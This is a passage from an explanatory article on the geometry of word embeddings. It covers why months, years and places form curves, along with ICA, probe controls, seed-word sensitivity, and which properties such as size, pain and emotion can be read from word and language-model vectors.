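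Barenholtz suggests a sharper test, using places whose names suggest a different location from the one described. For example, a story might put a town called Marseille two days' ride north of Chicago. Averaged word vectors would still pull the town towards France, but a model with a working map should be able to locate it correctly and identify the towns near it.

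## Why do months, years and places form curves instead of straight axes?

Latitude probes fitted on other continents put European places tens of degrees too far north or south, so word vectors don't seem to contain a single straight line from south to north. Karkada and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a yes/no attribute such as gender adds one pattern to the co-occurrence table, and so one direction to the vectors. A continuous property such as time or place adds many patterns, and as the property changes, words' positions along each resulting direction rise and fall like a wave.

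The theory applies to words spaced along some property, such as the months. It assumes that how much more often than chance two of these words co-occur depends only on the distance between them. January and February should then co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Mathematicians call this translation symmetry, because shifting every word by the same amount leaves the table of these co-occurrence rates unchanged.

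### Four seasons in a circle

Four equally spaced seasons are enough to show where the waves come from. Suppose the table has 0.8 for a season paired with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones.

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| spring | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| summer | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| autumn | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

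The scores 1, 0, −1, 0 for the four seasons are a cosine wave sampled at four points of the year. Winter's new score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2, and spring's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.4 × 0 = 0. Every new score is 1.2 times the old one, so the wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.2. By symmetry, shifting the wave by one season gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, the sine wave 0, 1, 0, −1. The scores 1, −1, 1, −1 have an eigenvalue of 0.2. The last eigenvector gives every season the same score, so it disappears when we subtract the average.

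Scaling the scores as before gives these coordinates.

| Season | Cosine wave | Sine wave | Alternating wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| spring | 0 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| summer | −0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.77 | −0.22 |

The first two columns put the seasons in order around a circle with a radius of 0.77. The third column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

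A single straight axis can't replace the circle of months. The direction from summer to winter separates those two seasons but puts spring and autumn at the same point. That direction is also arbitrary. The sine and cosine waves have equal eigenvalues, so the principal components could just as well run through any other pair of opposite points on the circle.

The twelve months also have waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year. If the table's entries fall by a factor of 2.7 for every three months of separation, the once-a-year wave has about three times the eigenvalue of the twice-a-year wave. The slowest waves are therefore the first principal components, and a plot of the first two shows a circle.

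### Horseshoes and sheets

Years don't wrap around, so their waves have to fit between a first year and a last one. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for table entries that fall exponentially with the gap between two years. If the years run from 1700 to 2020 and the entries fall by a factor of 2.7 every 80 years, their formula makes the first component a sine wave centred on 1860. It peaks around 1970 and then falls, so 2020 gets about the same first coordinate as 1920. The second component is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends. Plotting the two against each other gives an open curve like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

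Statisticians knew this shape long before word2vec. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) maps 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they voted differently in 2005. The map shows two horseshoes, one for each party. The paper derives the shape from a model in which the members stand on a single left–right line and only the distances between close neighbours are reliable. The bend therefore doesn't require a second political dimension. Similarly, a component that separates 1860 from both 1700 and 2020 doesn't represent a second property of years.

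Places vary in two dimensions, so their waves can run in any direction across the map, and the vectors form a bent sheet.

### How a linear probe reads a curve

A linear probe can still recover a date from these curves, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For the day of the year, numbered from 1 to 365, the best fit using only the once-a-year sine wave has an R² of 0.61. Adding the sine waves with two and three cycles per year raises it to 0.76 and then 0.83, and ten sine waves give 0.94. Each sine wave comes with a cosine wave that doesn't improve the fit, so an R² of 0.94 requires 20 components.

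Karkada and colleagues proved an upper bound on the share of variation that r components leave unexplained. The bound shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the property. Halving it takes twice as many components for a date but four times as many for latitude and longitude, because in two dimensions the number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency.

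This may partly explain why word vectors separate the world's regions but barely order places within a country. The slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, and a few hundred coordinates may not have room for the fast waves needed to tell Lyon from Marseille. But vectors that contained only a list of countries would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't confirm the theory.

The researchers tested the rate on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years and scoring them on 60 others. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate, even though the proof assumes a property that wraps around, which years do not. The error on the held-out years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe then had as many weights as examples. A penalty on large weights removed the spike.

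### Checks on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues computed the Wikipedia vectors from 2.72 billion words. They took the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M*, the bounded version of the PMI table, instead of running word2vec. If the table has the symmetry, the waves follow by algebra, so the useful test is whether real text has that symmetry.

For months, the table's entries fall with the gap between two months along the expected exponential curve, except for the entries that pair a month with itself. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the check on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average entry for each gap accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among pairs of months. The months' predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with their actual positions, against 0.35 when the researchers shuffled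 the labels. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also found the circle using a network that learns to compress lists of the words in a passage. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

The exceptions mostly have simple causes. "May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles cover the wars. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates followed the predicted waves. The theory correctly predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size. In its simple form, it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real ones are negative.

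Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many word families lack this symmetry. The choice of text also matters. They tested this with the names of stars and constellations, which a large language model arranges on a sphere, according to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026). Vectors from four guides for stargazers, with 131,000 words in total, had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, against 0.22 for shuffled labels. In the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times larger, co-occurrence had no detectable relation to position in the sky, because most of the names there referred to something else. The researchers selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them followed position, so the result doesn't show that such text is typical.

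### Checks on language models

The proofs apply only to vectors learned from co-occurrence counts. The evidence that the same explanation holds for language models is that their curves look similar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B before the theory existed. Karkada and colleagues found the month circle and the curve of years in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" was off the circle in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the model processed the sentence.

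For geography, they built an artificial table in which the co-occurrence of two American states depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Its main components are waves that vary gradually across the map of the 48 contiguous states. Vectors from Wikipedia, from Gemma 2 2B and from EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors, gave similar maps. The researchers compared the maps by eye, and also chose by eye how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance in the artificial table. For Gemma 2 2B they skipped the first component, which picked out states with two-part names such as New York.

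A model can arrange vectors in a circle without using the circle, and the gaps between the points may mean nothing. The 2024 paper found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for calendar arithmetic. But according to *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), OLMo-2-7B formed the geometry of months long before it could step from one month to the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the gaps between weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. If positions between the days represented times of day, late Monday should lie well on the way to Tuesday. But mentioning a time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. The weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate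 points arranged in a circle.

### Deleting the months

The month circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month–month entries in the table to zero, the chance level, and then computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates for the 25,000 words in the vocabulary. The months (again leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors nearly matched the original entries.

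The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. For the four seasons, we can set the whole season table to zero and add one seasonal word for each season, such as ski, blossom, beach and harvest. We give these words the original values of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.4 with the seasons and with one another. The strongest sine and cosine patterns then have an eigenvalue of 1.94 and put the seasons on a circle with a radius of 0.52. With ten seasonal words for each season, the radius is 0.71, close to the original 0.77.

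Real words behave similarly. After the deletion, a table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" left the months in no clear order. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. Random words from the vocabulary also reduced it, but more slowly.

This also suggests where the symmetry comes from. Suppose every seasonal word peaks at its own time of year and becomes rarer away from that peak in the same way as the others. If the peaks are spread evenly over the year, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the gap between their peaks. The time of year is then a latent variable, a hidden property that affects which words occur together. As with gender, the pattern appears in so many other words that deleting 144 entries barely changes it.

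### Trees

Kinds of things form a branching hierarchy rather than a cycle or a scale. An owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. WordNet, a database of English words, records this hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume that two words co-occur less the more steps separate them in the hierarchy, and their counts fit this assumption on average.

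In a hierarchy of seven words, organism is at the top, plant and animal are below it, flower and tree are under plant, and bird and fish are under animal. The fitted formula gives a table entry of 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps (bird and fish) and 0.01 for four steps (bird and flower). The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to a pattern in which all seven words have the same sign. In the pattern for the next eigenvalue, 2.71, the plant words have one sign and the animal words have the other. Two patterns share an eigenvalue of 1.80; one separates flower from tree, and the other separates bird from fish. The components thus split the hierarchy from the broadest distinction to the finest. Because these two eigenvalues are equal, a component in practice may mix the two splits, with flower and bird on one side and tree and fish on the other.

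Nava and Wyart sampled many trees of 15 words from WordNet, leaving out ambiguous words. The main components matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels, both in vectors computed from co-occurrence and in Gemma 2B. According to an earlier account of hierarchies in language models, the difference between "bird" and "animal" is at right angles to "animal" because this lets a model change a bird into a fish without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from their co-occurrence formula alone, so the angles aren't evidence that the model arranges its concepts for this purpose.

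### Where the word "axis" fits

In these theories, a single axis can fully describe only a yes/no property. For a year or a latitude, a fitted axis combines waves to approximate a straight line over the range of the labelled examples, and it can fail badly outside that range. For a cycle, any single axis gives the same score to some points on opposite sides of the circle. In a hierarchy, each split needs its own axis, and the one that separates birds from fish gives plants a score of zero.

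A word can have several of these properties at once. Karkada and colleagues worked out a model in which season and a set of yes/no attributes affect co-occurrence independently. The season patterns are then at right angles to the attribute patterns, so the vectors contain both a circle for season and straight axes for the attributes. As with gender, the separation is exact only if the properties are independent.

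## Are the axes in the vectors, or does the researcher supply them?

The attribute model predicts that word vectors contain a straight direction for each independent yes/no property. To find these directions, researchers can subtract the vectors of chosen words, fit a probe to labels, or split the vectors into components without labels and name the components afterwards. All three methods return an axis for any set of vectors, including random ones, so getting an axis is not evidence that training produced it.

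### Why single coordinates mean nothing

In the first made-up example, the gender axis ran diagonally across both coordinates. Word2vec's training objective doesn't favor axes that line up with the coordinates, because it depends on the vectors only through the dot products of word vectors with context vectors, and many different sets of vectors give the same dot products. The table uses the vectors for man and woman from that example and adds a context vector for "pregnant".

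| | Original | All vectors rotated by 45° | First coordinate doubled for words, halved for contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (word) | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (6, 1) |
| woman (word) | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) | (2, 3) |
| pregnant (context) | (−1, 2) | (−2.12, 0.71) | (−0.5, 2) |
| man · pregnant | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| woman · pregnant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine of man and woman | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products, so every prediction stays the same. But the first coordinate now separates man from woman on its own. Training can end at either version, or at any other rotation, depending on its random starting values.

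Rotation preserves lengths, distances and cosines, so it doesn't change nearest neighbours, analogy answers, positions along the man–woman axis or the accuracy of a linear probe. These depend on where the words lie relative to one another, and many different sets of coordinates can describe the same arrangement.

The last column shows a more troublesome case, in which the word vectors are stretched and the context vectors shrunk to match. This also preserves the dot products, but it changes the cosine between man and woman. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out that any invertible transformation of the word vectors preserves the dot products, as long as the context vectors undergo the reverse one. Parallel differences stay parallel, so man→woman still matches uncle→aunt, but positions on an axis can change. Cousin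 was halfway between man and woman in the original, but after the stretch its projection is much closer to man's.

In 300 dimensions, such a transformation has 90,000 free numbers, and rotations account for only 44,850. People who build vectors with singular value decomposition often tune one of the others, the power to which they raise the weights, and keep the value that does best on word tests. Carrington and colleagues warn that one embedding may seem better than another largely because of arbitrary choices like this. The problem seems smaller for word2vec in practice. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that retraining a model generally gives vectors that are nearly a pure rotation of the old ones.

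### Finding directions by their shape

Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, so they can blend properties that vary equally. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead uses the shape of the distribution along each direction.

The method first centres the vectors and rescales them along their principal components so that their spread is the same in every direction. Suppose one word in ten relates to cars and, independently, one in ten relates to Italy. Along the car direction, nine words in ten lie just below zero and the tenth lies far above it. This lopsided distribution has a skewness of 2.67, compared with 0 for a bell curve. Along the diagonal halfway between cars and Italy, the skewness is only 1.89, and along an equal mixture of ten such features it is 0.84. Because mixtures of independent features are closer to bell curves than the features themselves, the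 algorithm searches for the rotation that makes the distributions along the axes least like bell curves.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-coordinate skip-gram vectors trained on 17 million words of English. The highest-scoring words on one axis included "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another included "cars" and "ferrari". Most words scored highly on only a few axes. For example, "ferrari" scored highly on the cars axis and an Italian one, and "kurosawa" on a film axis and a Japanese one.

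They then applied ICA separately to vectors for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and found similar axes in each, among them axes for first names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea. As a stricter test, they translated English words into five languages by matching up the axes. ICA found the right word 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for principal components and 85 per cent for a method that fitted a transformation to known translations. Randomly rotating and stretching the vectors barely changed the ICA score, so the method recovers the same directions whatever the coordinates. But 19 per cent is well short of what "universal" in the paper's title suggests, and the researchers still needed translation pairs to match the axes between languages.

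Musil and Mareček, whose *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* reported the gender component in Wikipedia vectors, tested whether the components mean anything to people. They showed annotators the four most extreme words at one end of a component, along with a word from another component, and asked them to pick the outsider. The annotators succeeded 42 per cent of the time for independent components and 31 per cent for raw word2vec coordinates, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The realistic ceiling is about 50 per cent, because the test covered both ends of each component and most components seem to mean something at only one. On the same test, the language model GPT-3.5 scored 46 per cent on independent components, 28 on raw coordinates and 27 on principal components. The raw coordinates probably beat guessing because the words furthest along any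 direction tend to be close to one another.

The components were often very specific. In news text, one collected the surnames of famous people called David (Beckham, Letterman, Copperfield), and others collected abbreviations for members of the US Congress, basketball scores or percentages. A word either belongs to one of these categories or doesn't, and that tends to produce a lopsided distribution. A scale with words spread evenly along it is harder for ICA to find, and the circle of months has almost no pattern ICA can use, because twelve evenly spaced points are distributed in much the same way in every direction. ICA is therefore good at finding what a text is about but unreliable for finding a particular property the researcher cares about. It also works outside language, and Radzikowski and Chen used it to find 20 interpretable axes in ingredient vectors.

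The independence is only approximate. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) lists pairs of components that remain strongly related after the algorithm finishes.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled if each hidden factor behind the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture, changes only one coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can reliably find such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

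Suppose the objects in a set of pictures vary independently in size and brightness, and we describe each object by its percentile on both. We can convert the percentiles to positions on a bell curve, rotate by 45 degrees and convert back to get two new scales. An object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness ends up at the 76th on both new scales. The new scales are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but each mixes size with brightness. A model of the pictures that uses the new scales fits the data as well as one that uses size and brightness, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish between them.

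This doesn't rule out ICA on word vectors, because ICA makes further assumptions. Converting to a bell curve and back bends the space, so if the factors can combine only in straight-line mixtures, the trick fails unless the factors already follow bell curves. An older theorem, which Locatello and colleagues cite, guarantees that ICA can recover independent factors from such mixtures if their distributions aren't bell-shaped, though not their order, sign or scale. The attribute model fits these conditions well because it gives straight-line mixtures of yes/no properties. Real attributes fit them less well because they aren't fully independent. Gender, for instance, is correlated with occupation and topic. Even if ICA recovered the true independent factors of a text, they might not match concepts that people have names for.

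Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 neural networks, using six methods on seven sets of images whose factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. ICA gives more consistent results on word vectors. When Musil and Mareček ran it twice on the same vectors, a large proportion of the components from one run matched exactly one component from the other. This doesn't show whether the components would still match if the vectors were retrained too.

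### How easily chance produces an axis

Labels bring a different danger, because a direction can fit them perfectly even if they are arbitrary. Suppose someone has 57 items, each with a vector of 300 numbers, and wants a direction that separates the sweet ones from the rest. Unless the vectors happen to line up in some special way, some direction will perfectly separate any two groups the items are divided into, even if the groups are chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode sweetness.

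Subtracting one group's average vector from the other's is less flexible than fitting a probe, but chance still has a large effect. If the vectors vary equally in all 300 directions and 57 items are labelled at random, the two groups will differ along this axis by a Cohen's d of about 4.6. The square of d is roughly four times the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so d is still about 1.1 with 1,032 items, the size of the ingredient list in Radzikowski and Chen's first study. Real vectors vary mostly in fewer directions, which shrinks the effect, but a d of 1 on the items that defined the axis could still be mostly noise.

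Methods that don't use labels can also find patterns in noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that a search for directions that don't look like bell curves can turn up apparent structure when there are many dimensions relative to the number of items. They considered their own data safe from this, with 300 dimensions and 50,000 words, or 0.006 dimensions per word. With 300 dimensions and 1,032 items, the ratio is 0.29.

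### Testing an axis on new items

Cross-validation removes most of this problem, but only if the left-out items are not just variants of the items used to fit the axis. Radzikowski and Chen's raw ingredient list had 138 entries for beef, from "80% lean ground beef" to "beef tenderloin steak". An axis fitted on most of these would score well on the rest simply because they are all beef. Merging such entries, as the researchers did, makes the test fairer.

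A small sample also makes the score uncertain. For two unrelated rankings of 57 items, Spearman's ρ falls outside the range from −0.26 to 0.26 about one time in twenty. Someone who tests twenty properties should therefore expect about one such result by chance.

Another check is to give the probe a task that the vectors can help with only by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The table shows the percentage of words each probe labelled correctly in new text.

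| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real labels. The large neural network does nearly as well on the random labels, so its 97.3 on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large difference between the two scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to this one. The control task gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, so the control isn't much like a real language task.

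The probes could learn random labels because most words in the new text had also appeared in the training text. When researchers test a probe of static embeddings on words that weren't in its training data, it can predict random labels only by luck. The useful control in that case is to shuffle the real labels many times and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of settings, to measure the scores chance produces. An axis made from a few seed words needs a comparison with random directions instead, such as the one An and colleagues made for first names.

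### Changing the seed words

Cross-validation can show that an axis predicts something, but not that it measures the concept it is named after. If the researcher picks different words for the same concept, the result may change. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the result of the association test can even reverse. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the defining words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results were highly significant. With only one word on each side, the effect size is always 2, the maximum, in one direction or the other.

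That example is contrived, but Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, found similar trouble with word lists that researchers had actually used. They collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers, seven of which had reused lists from earlier work. Some lists built in the result. One for domestic work, for example, included "mom" and "mum", so any axis built from it would lean female. Two lists of surnames, meant to stand for Black and white Americans, both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the resulting axis hardly separated the two lists.

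Antoniak and Mimno showed how the choice of word list can affect a finding by imagining a scholar who asks whether reviews of romance novels describe women more negatively than reviews of history and biography do. They trained vectors on each set of reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to a list of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance vectors, but the results varied widely in the history and biography vectors, so whether the two genres seemed to differ depended on which list the scholar used.

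They also tested whether the pairing of the words mattered. With Bolukbasi's ten gender pairs, the first principal component of the differences stood out clearly, as in the original study. When they shuffled the pairs, so that a female word could be paired with any of the male words, no single component dominated. But for social class pairs, such as richest and poorest, the shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more variance than the intended pairs did. A dominant first component is therefore poor evidence that the axis measures the concept the researcher intended. An independent team reproduced the main results in *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022).

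### Changing the text sample

The sample of text matters too, especially when it is small. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno took collections such as 9,729 opinions from a US federal appeals court. For each setting, they drew documents at random with replacement to make a new collection of the same size, trained new vectors on it, and repeated this 50 times. In one run on the court opinions, the nearest words to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion". In another they included "incarceration" and "visit". A reader might conclude from the first list that the judges associate pregnancy with abortion law, and from the second that they associate it with prisons. No word made the top ten in all seven runs that the paper prints.

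Larger collections gave more stable results, as did resampling sentences instead of whole documents, since one long court opinion can repeat a rare word many times. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over many resampled collections, which produced stable results in every case they tested. The same method works for a word's cosine with an axis if the researcher rebuilds the axis in each run. Averaging the vectors themselves would not work, because each run can rotate them differently.

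## Which other properties can be read from text, and which are missing?

Gender and geography have been studied far more than other properties. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of the rest. It built axes for 17 properties, from size to religiosity, and compared the results with people's ratings.

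### Fifty-two tests with antonyms

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous. A single cosine between the two words can't capture both facts, but separate axes for size and danger can. For the size axis, Grand and colleagues subtracted the vectors for small, little and tiny from those for large, big and huge in every combination and averaged the nine differences. For danger, they did the same with safe, harmless and calm at one end and dangerous, deadly and threatening at the other. Their GloVe vectors came from about 42 billion words of web text.

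The nine differences for a property are only loosely parallel. On average, each has a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of about 58 degrees. The axes of different properties are far less aligned, with an average cosine of about 0.1.

The researchers projected nine categories of items, including animals, clothing, professions and US states, onto the axes that suited each category, which gave 52 tests. In each test, 25 people rated the items on a slider between the same two sets of words.

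Across 52 tests, the median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47. In the median test, the projections put 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both measures were better than chance in 32 of the tests. Noise in the ratings explains little of the shortfall, because the average ratings from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.94. Word2vec vectors did worse than GloVe, with a median correlation of 0.33.

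The table shows some of the correlations.

| Property | Better than chance on both measures | Not better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, animals 0.70 | |
| Danger | weather 0.79, cities 0.71, sports 0.38 | |
| Wetness | animals 0.79, weather 0.51 | |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67 | cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61 | states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
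| Wealth | professions 0.53, states 0.52, clothing 0.37 | |
| Speed | | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Weight | | animals 0.07 |
| Loudness | | animals −0.08 |
| Cost | | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Weight is the most puzzling failure. Large animals are generally heavy, so vectors that put animals in rough order of size must also contain rough information about their weight. The weight axis did not recover this information, perhaps because words such as "light" and "heavy" have many other uses. A low score can therefore mean that the text contains little information about a property or that the chosen words define a poor axis. Fitting a probe to some of the ratings and testing it on the rest would help to distinguish these explanations.

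An axis works much better when it is built from words at both ends. When Grand and colleagues projected items onto only one end of each scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. "Big" and "small" occur in many of the same contexts, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The results didn't depend only on obvious cases such as whales and mice. Without the ten most extreme items in each list, the median correlation in the 32 successful tests was still 0.47, down from 0.61, and narrowing the range of items lowers almost any correlation.

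### Class and other social judgements

Wealth differs from size because people have to judge how "rich" a first name or a sport is. The class axes in *The Geometry of Culture* concern the same sort of judgement. In *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles and found that the vectors linked obesity to gender, immorality, poor health and low social class.

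These links with body weight can change over time. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster point out that fatness once signalled prosperity, while thinness signalled poverty and illness, so vectors trained on older text might reverse the link with class. This dependence on the source text makes cultural axes useful to social scientists. Matsui and Ferrara note that researchers often fit vectors to a narrow collection of text to capture its particular associations. Such an axis should therefore be checked against a survey of people from the same time and place.

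### Pain and emotion

Whether a sentence describes something painful depends on all its words, so Barenholtz averaged the vectors of each sentence's words to test how much of this meaning static vectors capture. The sentences came from a 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, which reported a pain direction in the internal vectors of 25 open language models. Each sentence describes a situation, such as a knife cutting the speaker's finger, and ends with "I feel:". The main set has 100 sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, and 100 controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, neutral situations and painless bodily sensations.

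The pain axis runs from the average control to the average pain sentence, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence lies further along the axis than a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Barenholtz scored the axis only on held-out sentences, and used two extra sets of controls to test whether it also separated pain from everyday statements and from intense positive experiences.

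| Method | Main controls | Everyday statements | Intense positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting keywords | 0.73 | | |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Word2vec | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| FastText | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | | |

Static vectors score about halfway between keyword counting and the language models. The last column suggests that their scores partly reflect how intense an experience is, rather than whether it hurts. Tagliabue and colleagues give no scores for the two extra sets but report that every language model separated pain from both. Static vectors are at a disadvantage here because a word like "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

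The evidence that the direction is specific to pain originally included its low cosines with the directions for fear and negative emotion. In a later version, Tagliabue and colleagues showed that these values were low partly because of how they had built the pain direction. The controls they subtracted included sentences about fear, which pushed the direction away from fear. When they subtracted only neutral sentences, the cosine with fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors.

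For emotions, Barenholtz re-examined a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters feeling a given emotion, and told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so that the resulting directions would reflect the emotion and not the word for it. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another model had written from the same instructions.

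Axes built from averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of stories on new topics, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. The AUC for separating each emotion from the other eleven was 0.84 to 0.88. Even axes built from the emotions' names alone were right 28 to 33 per cent of the time. Banning a word doesn't remove the words that usually occur near it. For example, one story about desperation describes a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and many of its words often occur near "desperate".

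The same thing happened in text written without a ban on emotion words. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82 on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and it fell by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

As with geography, the comparison doesn't cover experiments that change a model's internal vectors. In such experiments, adding the pain direction made models express worthlessness and failure, and emotion directions changed Claude's output.

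### Touch, taste and movement

According to Grand and colleagues, earlier studies found that word vectors capture roughly which senses an object involves, but capture its detailed perceptual properties less well than encyclopaedic facts about it or what it is used for.

Language models have a similar weakness. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven of the scales are general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the foot or mouth.

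The benchmark was the agreement between two individual people. The table gives the number of scales with no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports the gap for two of the models. For GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.64 on the general scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor scales. For GPT-4, which also learned from images, the medians were 0.77 and 0.57. On the visual scale, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76, and GPT-4 tended to improve more on scales more closely related to vision. This suggests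 that the images helped, but the two models differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't described.

Accepting images does not ensure that a model gives good ratings. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's on the visual scale and 0.36 on taste.

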